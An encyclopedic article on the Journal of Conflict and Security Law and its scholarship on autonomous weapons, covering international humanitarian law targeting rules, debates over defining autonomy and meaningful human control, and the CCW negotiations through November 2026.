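# The Journal of Conflict and Security Law and legal scholarship on autonomous weapons

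## The journal and the law its authors apply

The Journal of Conflict and Security Law (JCSL) is a peer-reviewed journal on the international law of war and security. Oxford University Press publishes it three times a year. Since 2013 it has occasionally published articles on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. States and scholars still dispute that definition and whether existing law is enough to govern such weapons.

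### From Nottingham to Oxford

The international lawyers Eric Myjer and Nigel White founded the journal in 1996 as the *Journal of Armed Conflict Law*, with Nottingham University Press. Four volumes came out between 1996 and 1999. Oxford University Press then took the journal over and gave it its present title, but continued the volume numbering, so the first Oxford issue, in June 2000, was volume 5, issue 1. According to the Canadian Centre for Architecture's catalogue, the journal appeared twice a year until 2003 and three times a year since 2004.

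The new title suited the journal's wide scope. Myjer and White (2024), in *Taking stock after a quarter of a century*, quote its original description, which covers a conflict from arms control and prevention, through the decision to use force and the conduct of military operations, to peace agreements and rebuilding. Peacekeeping and other forms of collective security can occur at any stage. According to the journal's own description, reproduced on the legal website dipublico, its intended readers include government officials and military lawyers as well as academics.

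Myjer and White stepped down as editors-in-chief at the end of December 2024. Alison Duxbury, Dieter Fleck and Nicholas Tsagourias succeeded them and issued a call for papers, which the European Society of International Law posted. The call particularly emphasized new technologies, across the law on resort to force, the law on the conduct of war, international criminal law and arms control. Abstracts were due by 1 March 2025.

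It is unconfirmed whether all three are still in post in December 2026. The latest firm evidence is the Spring 2025 issue, which opens with an editorial by "Alison Duxbury and others". The journal's entry in the legal database LexisWeb runs to the July 2026 issue, but it still lists Myjer and White as editors and describes the journal as "bi-annual", so it is not reliable evidence of who is on the present team. The entry also records that the July issue announced a Myjer-White Prize.

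### The rules, and a radar near a village

Articles in the journal rely mostly on two bodies of law. Jus ad bellum is the law on when a state may resort to force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits force between states. The two accepted exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack, under Article 51, and action that the Security Council authorises. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or jus in bello, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight and binds the aggressor and the victim equally.

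In a hypothetical case, State A is at war with State B, and a commander in A's army launches a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The commander limits it to a ten-kilometre square for three hours. B's army operates several air-defence radars inside the square, and there is a village close by. The munition compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of signals from B's military radars. If it finds a match, it attacks without any further human decision.

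If A began the war unlawfully, the strike is part of an unlawful use of force even if it destroys a radar and harms no civilians. Even if A is lawfully defending itself, it is not allowed to attack the village.

The main IHL rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Some important military powers, including the United States, are not parties to it, but states widely accept its core targeting rules as customary law, which binds non-parties too.

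**Distinction** (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. B's air-defence radars easily meet this test, but a civilian weather radar at the edge of the village does not. If B's army starts using the weather radar to track A's aircraft, that use can turn it into a military objective, but its signal stays the same, so a library of signals contains no information about the change.

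**Proportionality** (Article 51(5)(b), repeated in Article 57) applies even when the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the rule refers to expected harm and anticipated advantage, lawyers judge an attack on what the attacker could foresee, and the number of people who died does not settle whether it was proportionate. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Suppose that one of B's radars stands beside the village clinic and the commander expects a strike on it to kill three civilians. If the radar covers the route of an air raid planned for that night, the advantage could justify the attack. If A has since called off the raid, the same three deaths could well be excessive.

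(Jus ad bellum has a proportionality requirement of its own, which is easy to confuse with this one. It concerns the scale of A's whole defensive campaign, measured against what A needs to do to repel the attack on it.)

**Precautions in attack** (Article 57) are duties of conduct. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. For the radar strike, the commander might study recent images of the area, redraw the box to leave out the village, and launch when the clinic is closed. A radio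 link would let the commander recall the munition. Without one, nobody can stop it if a bus full of villagers pulls up next to the radar, so their safety depends on what the commander foresaw before launch.

Much of what JCSL publishes on these rules is not about autonomy. In the Summer 2018 issue, Maurice Cotter examined proportionality and dual-use objects, which have both civilian and military uses, through the war crimes proceedings over the destruction of the Old Bridge of Mostar. Luigi Daniele (Spring 2024) and Aurel Sari (Summer 2025) wrote about what makes civilian harm "incidental", which determines what harm counts in the proportionality test. Emma Breeze (December 2024) wrote about precautions and the duty to act on intelligence. Anyone assessing the radar strike would need to answer the same questions whether a pilot or software picked the target.

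### Articles on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2013 to 2026

The list below includes two reviews and two borderline articles, one on missile shields and one on unmanned underwater vehicles.

- Spring 2013, 18(1): Chantal Grut, *The Challenge of Autonomous Lethal Robotics to International Humanitarian Law*.
- Summer 2014, 19(2): Francis Grimal, *Missile Defence Shields: Automated and Anticipatory Self-Defence?*
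- Summer 2017, 22(2): Merel Ekelhof, *Complications of a Common Language*, on why autonomous weapons are hard to talk about.
- Spring 2018, 23(1): Francis Grimal and Jae Sundaram, *Combat Drones: Hives, Swarms, and Autonomous Action?*
- Winter 2021, 26(3): Geoff Gordon, a review essay on the book *War and Algorithm*.
- Spring 2022, 27(1): Elliot Winter, *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principles of International Humanitarian Law*.
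- Summer 2023, 28(2): Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems*.
- Spring 2024, 29(1): Brendan Walker-Munro, *Can Autonomous Weapon Systems be Seized?*, on the law of prize and war booty.
- December 2024, 29(3): Sanjeet Ruhal, *The evolving seascape of naval warfare*, on unmanned underwater vehicles.
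- July 2026, 31(2): a book review headed *Law as cover*, on "juridical warfare" and autonomous targeting.

The list is incomplete. The journal publishes three issues a year, which makes 42 from 2013 to the end of 2026. Complete contents lists were available for 25 of them and partial lists for five, mostly from posts on the blog International Law Reporter. No list was available for 18(3), 19(3), 21(3), 25(3), 27(2), 27(3), 28(1), 28(3), 29(2), 30(3), 31(1) and 31(3), the last of which may not be out yet. The search also covered only titles, so it would miss an article that deals with autonomy but doesn't indicate this in its title.

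Even so, autonomous weapons are clearly a small share of what JCSL prints. The 25 complete lists contain 152 articles, excluding editorials and reviews, and six of these articles, about 4%, have "autonomous" in the title. Current wars and the older problems of security law take up far more of the journal. The Spring 2019 issue, for example, had two articles on Yemen, two on Syria and one on Libya's chemical weapons.

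The new editors' interest in technology has not visibly changed this yet. The Summer 2025 issue had an article on cyber operations and another on infrasound, ultrasound and microwaves as weapons. The July 2026 issue had one on social media and incitement to genocide. Neither had a full article on autonomous weapons. However, two of the missing issues, 30(3) and 31(1), fall between them and could well contain papers that answered the call.

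### Resort to force and cyber operations

No title in the available lists combines artificial intelligence with jus ad bellum. Grimal's 2014 article on missile shields comes closest. Article 51 of the Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long argued over whether a state may act before it is attacked. A shield that fires automatically at an incoming missile leaves no time for anyone to decide whether an armed attack is under way, so the people who set its triggers have in effect decided beforehand. Other journals have addressed the subject more directly, as in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*, published in the Case Western Reserve Journal of International Law, Vol. 47 No. 1 (2015).

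JCSL has given more room to cyber operations. In the Spring 2014 issue, Marco Roscini wrote on cyber operations as a means of stopping nuclear proliferation. The third issue of 2016 had at least three articles on non-state actors in cyberspace. In *Beyond State-Centrism*, Schmitt and Watts (2016) observed that international law developed around states partly because states had far greater resources and capabilities than anyone else, and argued that cyber operations have narrowed that difference. Saxon (2016), in *Violations of International Humanitarian Law by Non-State Actors During Cyberwarfare*, discussed the difficulties of investigating and prosecuting such violations, and a third article dealt with international responsibility for cyber acts. In the Spring 2020 issue, Samuli Haataja examined whether other states may join an injured state in taking countermeasures, which are otherwise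 unlawful acts meant to press a wrongdoer to stop.

Two later articles bear on the radar case, in which A disables B's radar with malware but leaves the hardware intact. If this is an "attack", the targeting rules apply in full. Giacomo Biggio's Summer 2025 article concerns the "loss of functionality" approach, under which disabling a system can count as an attack even without physical damage. Ori Pomson's Summer 2023 article concerns whether computer data are "objects" under IHL. If they are not, the rules that protect civilian objects do not cover a file that A deletes.

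### Where else the debate takes place

Other journals have published more of the debate over autonomous weapons. One rough measure is the LAWS & War Crimes Project's *Bibliography* (2019), a working list from researchers at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. Its section on regulation has 55 entries, including seven articles from the International Review of the Red Cross, seven from International Law Studies, three from the Harvard National Security Journal and one, Ekelhof's, from JCSL. The compilers did not aim for completeness, and they left out Grut's article, which was already six years old, so the count reflects what one group of specialists had available more than it reflects quality.

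The outlets also differ in their institutional ties. The editor-in-chief and managing editor of the International Review of the Red Cross both work at the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions. International Law Studies comes from the US Naval War College and has recently published many articles on military AI, on subjects from targeting software to criminal liability. The Harvard National Security Journal published an early article on autonomous weapons by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher in 2013, the same year as Grut's article.

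Newer work on AI is also appearing in more specialised journals. The second 2025 issue of the Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies includes Emelie Andersin's article on the use in Gaza of Lavender, an AI decision-support system, which recommends targets to people who formally decide. In 2026 the Asia Pacific Journal of International Humanitarian Law published a special issue on AI and warfare, as the Centre for International Law (2026) in Singapore announced. None of the JCSL contents lists available for 2013 to 2026 shows a special issue on the subject. The journal has published single articles on it, often years apart.

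## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and how much human control is required

An autonomous weapon is commonly defined as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition began as an internal rule of the US Department of Defense. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, traces it to a 2012 directive. The directive's current version, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, keeps the definition almost unchanged. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and most academics use much the same words.

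Ekelhof (2017), in *Complications of a Common Language*, argued that this shared vocabulary can make the debate harder because people use the same words to mean different things. She was then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, with funding from the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs. She picked out three terms on which the definition rests: "autonomy", "target selection and attack" and "human intervention". People who understand these terms differently can disagree about whether the same weapon meets the definition.

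### Three terms, several meanings

"Autonomy" can mean that nobody intervenes while a machine does its job. In that sense, autonomous weapons have existed since at least 1980, when the US Navy's Phalanx gun entered service. Phalanx searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and shoots at them without input from an operator. But the word can also suggest something closer to independent judgement. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a working paper from the University of Exeter, notes that the United Kingdom took this view in 2018, when it told other states that Phalanx can detect a target using parameters set by its controller, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning.

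The ICRC tried to avoid the problem in 2014 by looking at functions instead of whole machines. It singled out the "critical functions" of finding and attacking targets, because few people object when modern weapons navigate, manage their sensors and diagnose their own faults without help.

This makes the meaning of "target selection and attack" more important. Selection is much harder to define than attack, which most states take to mean directing violence at a person or object. In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, staff first place a possible target on a candidate list, check the intelligence behind it, and review whether it is a lawful military objective. Commanders then rank the targets that pass and approve some for attack, and whoever carries out the strike must still confirm that they have the right object. No deployed weapon does all of this alone, but quite a few already select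 targets if "selection" means only finding an object that fits a description.

The term "human intervention" leaves open when a person must intervene. A commander who decides which radar signals go into a munition's library intervenes before launch. An operator with a recall button could intervene but may never do so. The US directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. Someone who glances at a screen for a few seconds before approving each target a machine proposes does intervene every time. Some delegations fear that such rubber-stamping would be enough to take a weapon outside a future treaty.

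Ekelhof described her article as a map for people entering the debate. She did not offer a better definition, and doubted that any viable one could settle the disputes. This approach makes sense if the problem is the words themselves, since a new definition that used the same words would have the same problem. But a map is of limited use to someone drafting a treaty, who must eventually specify which weapons the treaty covers.

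### One munition, several answers

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, works much like the one State A launched near the village. It attacks any radar in its area whose signal matches one in its library. Is it an autonomous weapon?

The Harpy is clearly an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's 2015 definition. At the time, the ICRC took "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and the Harpy does all of this. It also counts as autonomous if "select" means finding a particular member of a category that a person has chosen.

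If "select" instead includes choosing the category of target, the commander does part of the selecting by deciding that the munition should attack military radars. Someone could then argue that the Harpy does not select targets without human intervention. The British reading from 2018 also seems to exclude the Harpy, since comparing a signal with a stored list is hardly reasoning by the weapon itself.

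A fourth reading treats selection strictly as a choice between alternative targets. On this reading, the Harpy selects a target when three radars are transmitting, but not when there is only one and its only options are to attack it or keep circling. This is a poor basis for a legal category, because the same weapon could count as autonomous or not depending on how many radars the enemy had switched on.

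The American HARM missile is easier to classify. An aircrew can fire it at one radar that they have already identified, and it homes in on that radar's emissions. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. But Sari notes that an operator can widen a homing weapon's settings so that it may attack any target of a given class within a search area, which makes it behave much more like the Harpy. The phrase "specific target groups" is also ambiguous. If A's commander knows that there are exactly three military radars in the box and orders the munition to destroy them, the commander could be said to have selected either a specific group or only a category.

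### Sari's alternative

Sari found the same problem with "identify", a word that states have repeatedly added to and removed from the draft definition in the UN talks. He counted five meanings in the record: detecting something's presence, confirming that an object is the one intended, matching an object to a stored profile, building that profile before launch, and classifying an object in law as a military objective. The chair of the talks acknowledged in 2025 that "multiple versions of identification" were in play. This is good evidence for Ekelhof's thesis, and it comes from the negotiators themselves nine years later.

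Unlike Ekelhof, Sari proposes a solution, which is to return to "select and engage", read "select" broadly enough to include identification, and stop arguing over the verbs. He thinks it is more useful to ask which selection tasks people perform before they activate the weapon and which they leave to it. With the Harpy, people choose the area and the library of radar signatures, and the munition finds the individual radar.

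This matters because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify their targets. Sari argues that this duty concerns the actual object of attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The ICRC suggests that the operator must complete verification before launch. Sari thinks this is impossible for a weapon like the Harpy, because nobody knows at launch which radar it will attack. Proportionality cannot be assessed at that point either, because it depends on what the target is.

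A defender of the ICRC's position could answer that Article 57 requires only what is feasible, and that a commander who has checked every radar in a small area has done enough. That seems right for a ten-minute flight over empty desert, but much less convincing for a three-hour flight beside a village. Sari's approach shows what people have delegated but does not by itself settle how much they may delegate.

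### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The Future of Life Institute, in *Six experts explain the killer robots debate*, credits the phrase to the group's Richard Moyes. The phrase let campaigners start from what people must do, without first defining autonomy. Article 36 later listed some of its elements: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and the place of use, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability afterwards.

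Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini made the idea more exact by assigning people three roles. A person must act as a fail-safe, able to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. Someone must be accountable for what happens. And a moral agent, which in their view a machine is not, must make decisions over life and death. The control this requires varies by weapon, so they reject a single rule for all weapons. But because nobody can be sure how these weapons will behave, they set a high level of control as the default. States could allow less only by international agreement, for specified weapons and uses, and only if they agreed that the lower level still preserved all three roles.

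Critics object that "meaningful" sets no enforceable standard. For example, a commander might study an area for two hours and then launch a munition that nobody can recall, while an operator might approve forty targets at twenty seconds each. The term provides no way to decide which of them has meaningful control. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is no more precise.

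The objection is serious but weaker than it seems. IHL already relies on open words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which military manuals and courts have gradually clarified. But courts can interpret those words because they are in a treaty. The default rule that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose would also need treaty text, and none exists for meaningful human control.

Ekelhof later argued that control in military targeting is spread across a whole organisation and over time. The phrase often calls to mind one person at a trigger, looking at a target and deciding, which she said reflects a poor understanding of targeting. Planners set objectives, analysts study targets, lawyers review them, and other specialists choose the weapon and estimate civilian harm. By the time an aircrew takes off, others have made most of the important decisions. A crew that drops a satellite-guided bomb through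 cloud may never see what it hits, but few people call that bomb autonomous.

Those who want control over each attack accept that planning matters, but they worry that it can replace judgement about a particular strike. If a commander may treat everything a munition does over a large area and several hours as one attack, a single decision at the start covers targets that nobody has looked at. In the village example, planning at headquarters would not reveal the bus that pulls up beside the radar after launch.

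Ekelhof is persuasive about where control lies in ordinary operations, but the comparison with a satellite-guided bomb is weaker than it first appears, because a person chose where the bomb lands. With a Harpy, the last step in choosing the target happens after people have finished their part, and Sari ties the duty of verification to that step.

### The talks in Geneva, 2014 to 2025

States have argued over both questions within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's parties asked their chair in 2013 to convene an informal meeting of experts. Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017.

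In 2019 the states adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not binding and do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

At their 2023 meeting, the treaty's parties gave the group a more ambitious task. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), it was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and the mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair used a "rolling text", a draft revised after successive rounds of discussion. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

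The central verbs kept changing. The table follows the wording as Sari reports it.

| Date | Functions that make a weapon autonomous | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" | Autonomy in one function can be enough |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage", or support for these tasks | Support for the three tasks also counts |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Engagement plus either of the others |
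| May 2025 | "select and engage" | The chair treats identification as part of selection |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | All three again, with no agreed meaning of "identify" |

If the definition uses "and", the rules cover only weapons that perform all three functions alone, and a state could escape them by giving a person a token part in one function. If it uses "or", one function is enough, and the rules could reach homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. The two camps were not always consistent. At the first session of 2025, the delegations that wanted "and" cited the 2019 report as authority, although that report says "or". A group of states that included the United States used "or" in a 2022 paper, but its 2023 draft articles used "and" in the preamble and "or" in Article 2.

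The June 2026 draft also included language meant to address the Harpy problem. A weapon could still count as autonomous if a person had determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people responsible for the attack had determined "the specific target or group of targets". This wording covers the Harpy in its normal use and excludes a HARM fired at one known radar, but it leaves the case of the commander with three known radars unresolved.

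### The September 2026 text

The group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, ended with a report that all its members accepted. Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The Harpy appears to qualify because the test is what a system is capable of, and the Harpy's warhead can kill even though it may often destroy an empty radar vehicle.

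In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post for the blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari welcomed the report as a diplomatic breakthrough but criticised the new wording. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", so a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where the sensors that find, check and pass on a target may change from day to day, nobody can say in advance which of them are part of the weapon. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed, but on the wording alone, Sari has the better argument.

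The report appears to be weaker on human control. Earlier drafts had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In October, the Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21) reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that the UN text no longer included wording on human control and protection. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

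### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was to decide whether to negotiate. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) also reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject.

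Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives the fullest account of the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. The majority then made concessions step by step. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions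 had been removed.

The states therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its content and legal status open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, a post on a Swiss law professor's blog, agrees that the conference of the treaty's 128 parties produced no specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Support for binding rules is broad. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In September 2025, Brazil had spoken for 42 countries when it called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research put that group at more than 70. That group can't be compared directly with the 98 states, because accepting a text as a basis for talks is a smaller commitment than backing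 a treaty. Løvold names Russia and the United States as the main opponents, with Russia refusing the word "negotiate" and both working to weaken the text.

Under the consensus rule, either of them can also block the next stage. On 18 November the ICRC, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control, but the decision three days later set no standard of control. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both resulting treaties contain real prohibitions, but Russia and the United States joined neither.

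## Whether autonomous weapons can obey the rules on targeting, and who answers if they do not

The legal argument over "killer robots" took shape with Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away and argued that they would not be consistent with IHL. In Spring 2013, Chantal Grut published an article in the JCSL on the challenge that "autonomous lethal robotics" poses to IHL. In 2022, Elliot Winter, who teaches international law at Newcastle University, examined in the same journal whether autonomous weapons are compatible with IHL's principles. His 2020 article in the International and Comparative Law Quarterly had dealt only with distinction.

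Winter also gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in February 2023. According to Newcastle Law School's briefing *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* (2023), he said that AI could perform specific tasks such as image recognition but lacked the reasoning to tell combatants from non-combatants or to assess acceptable collateral damage, so people had to keep meaningful control. He was describing the AI of early 2023, which was much weaker at reasoning than today's. His distinction is still useful because the targeting rules require both recognising objects and judging situations, which are different abilities.

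### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Some weapons are unlawful however carefully a commander uses them. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. In *Out of the Loop*, a reply to Human Rights Watch, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argued that only some conceivable autonomous weapons would fail this test, and that the others would be unlawful only when used in breach of the rules.

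A munition that dived at any radio signal, including those from mobile phones, would probably be unlawful in itself. The radar-hunting munition that State A launched near the village is different because over empty desert it would hit little besides military radars. If it hits the civilian weather radar, the problem is the commander's decision to send it where that could happen. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, therefore opposed a ban, which might also rule out weapons that harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

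Schmitt and Thurnher also argued that a ban was premature because no such weapons "have even left the drawing board". That argument has dated badly. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls the deployment of increasingly autonomous weapons a fact of contemporary conflicts. Armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that these limits are loosening. This record supports Schmitt and Thurnher's view that lawful uses exist, but it comes mostly from places where few civilians were at risk.

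### Distinction

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot obey this rule. Wood argues that in a war between regular armies, much of distinction is object recognition, in which a sensor has to establish whether something is a tank, a jet or an ammunition depot. Warships and incoming missiles have no real civilian lookalikes. An anti-tank weapon might mistake a heavy construction vehicle for its target, but that makes the weapon unlawful to use in some places, not unlawful in itself.

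People are harder to classify. Article 41 protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. Critics say a machine would have to read intentions to obey this rule. Wood answers that the treaty protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the enemy does not have to guess. Raised hands, a white flag and a dropped rifle are visible patterns, and Wood reports that some existing platforms can recognise such gestures.

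Deciding whether a wounded fighter is protected takes more judgement, because the treaty protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. Infantry clearing a trench may see that a man has lost his weapon and cannot move, while a helicopter crew overhead may see only a figure on the ground. Under the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, a court judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wood applies the same reasoning to a weapon with poor sensors.

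This is fair if the weapon replaces the helicopter. An army that sends the weapon into a trench that soldiers could have cleared has chosen to know less, and should have to justify that choice. Wood does accept that a limited system would be too risky for some missions.

The hardest cases come in wars where fighters wear no uniform. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A lookout or someone phoning in the position for a mortar strike may be taking part, but looks like everyone else in the street. Wood suggests programming the weapon to treat such people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence that they are taking part. That would be lawful, but it would spare many real lookouts. A commander who was losing men to mortar fire would have a strong reason to relax the setting.

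Wood thinks a machine can more easily recognise armed participation, such as when someone points a weapon at friendly troops or at people the law protects. But looters are normally civilians, so a shopkeeper who raises a rifle at them fits this description, even though defending a shop is not taking part in the war. The machine could identify the rifle and its direction perfectly and still wrongly classify the shopkeeper as a participant.

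How long this will remain beyond machines is uncertain. According to a recent policy paper from GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, AI still falls short of a trained soldier's judgement but could catch up before long. Even a much better model would need information about what happened in the street before the person raised the rifle, and a small munition may have arrived only seconds earlier, too late to have observed much of it.

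### Proportionality

A computer can help with one side of this rule by estimating how many people will be in a building at noon and how far a blast will reach. But such models often leave out secondary explosions and later effects, such as a hospital losing power.

Military advantage is harder to put into numbers, because it depends on what the commander intends to do next. The radar beside the clinic was valuable only while A planned to fly past it. Even with good estimates of the harm and the advantage, someone must still decide whether the harm is "excessive". Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the same information, but two reasonable commanders may well disagree.

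If a programmer gave the weapon a limit on civilian deaths, whoever chose the limit would have made the legal judgement without knowing the target's military value.

The United States had some experience of this problem before AI. In 2011 it introduced "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a superior. The value was sometimes zero, and reportedly thirty for some operations. A strike below the cut-off could still be unlawful, but critics argue that officers came to treat deaths below it as acceptable and thought less about how to avoid them. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

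AI decision-support systems, which armed forces have used in Ukraine and Gaza, raise the same concern on a larger scale. A person still approves each strike, but an officer who sees "expected civilian deaths: 4" on a screen, with forty more targets waiting, may treat the estimate as the legal answer. People tend to trust a machine's output too readily (psychologists call this automation bias), and officers who rely on the software for years may lose the skill to challenge it. Supporters reply that the software gives commanders information no human staff could assemble in time. Both sides could be right, because better estimates do not help much if the officer has only twenty seconds to consider them.

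A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, suggests that a commander might lawfully authorise a fully autonomous weapon if the commander determines before launch that "any of its possible actions" within a defined area and a limited time would be proportionate.

Suppose there are three military radars in A's box. A strike on either of the first two would kill nobody, and a strike on the third, beside the clinic, would kill three civilians. If the munition is equally likely to hit each radar, the expected toll is one death. A commander who weighed that average against the value of a typical radar might approve the launch. Under the blog's stricter test, the commander must ask whether destroying the radar beside the clinic would by itself justify three deaths, and if it would not, must redraw the box or cancel the launch.

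This works well if the commander knows where the radars are. But B could drive a mobile radar into a school playground an hour after launch, and the munition could then make an attack that nobody had assessed.

### Precautions in attack

Article 57 places the duty to verify targets, as far as is feasible, on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues that the article prescribes an analysis and does not require human judgement in targeting decisions. In the future, weapons may do this analysis as well as people or better. Jensen points out that states in the CCW talks have never agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting targets. He also quotes the lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the human-centred approach as a product of history and thinks lawyers should explore an alternative.

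The ICRC interprets the same rules in the opposite way. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it said that the rules require context-specific judgements by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that any AI used in an attack must enable combatants to make those judgements.

The wording partly supports Jensen. Under the cancellation clause, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once a problem becomes apparent. The clause does not specify who must do this, so a munition that turned away when it detected a bus could satisfy it. But the verification clause refers to those who plan or decide, and other defenders of autonomous weapons make that clause harder for Jensen to accommodate. Wood insists that such a weapon cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, because it only executes a process for the people who launched it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in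 the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise says that these weapons do not "decide". If they are right, a weapon cannot be one of "those who plan or decide", and the duty to verify stays with people.

Commanders may rely on a machine's analysis, just as they have long relied on radar operators and intelligence software. Jensen seems right that Article 57 does not require a person to look at every target. But a person must judge whether the machine's analysis is good enough for the particular place and time of the attack.

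Timing makes the duty to cancel an attack especially hard to fulfil. Schmitt and Thurnher expected the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop, partly because an enemy can jam the link to a remotely operated weapon and because combat may become too fast for operators. In the same conditions, nobody can recall a munition. If the munition senses only radar signals, nobody will learn that a bus has arrived. The commander can then protect the passengers only before launch, for instance by choosing another weapon.

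The autonomous weapon would sometimes be the less harmful choice. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and an office building next door. Proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre and might damage the offices. A small autonomous drone would target only people in combat dress or carrying weapons, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the attacker would have to use the drone, because Article 57 requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm.

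An obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone selects and shoots the cleaner. Wood replies that the rule of distinction applies to attacks, and that the attacker has directed this attack at the command centre whichever weapon they use.

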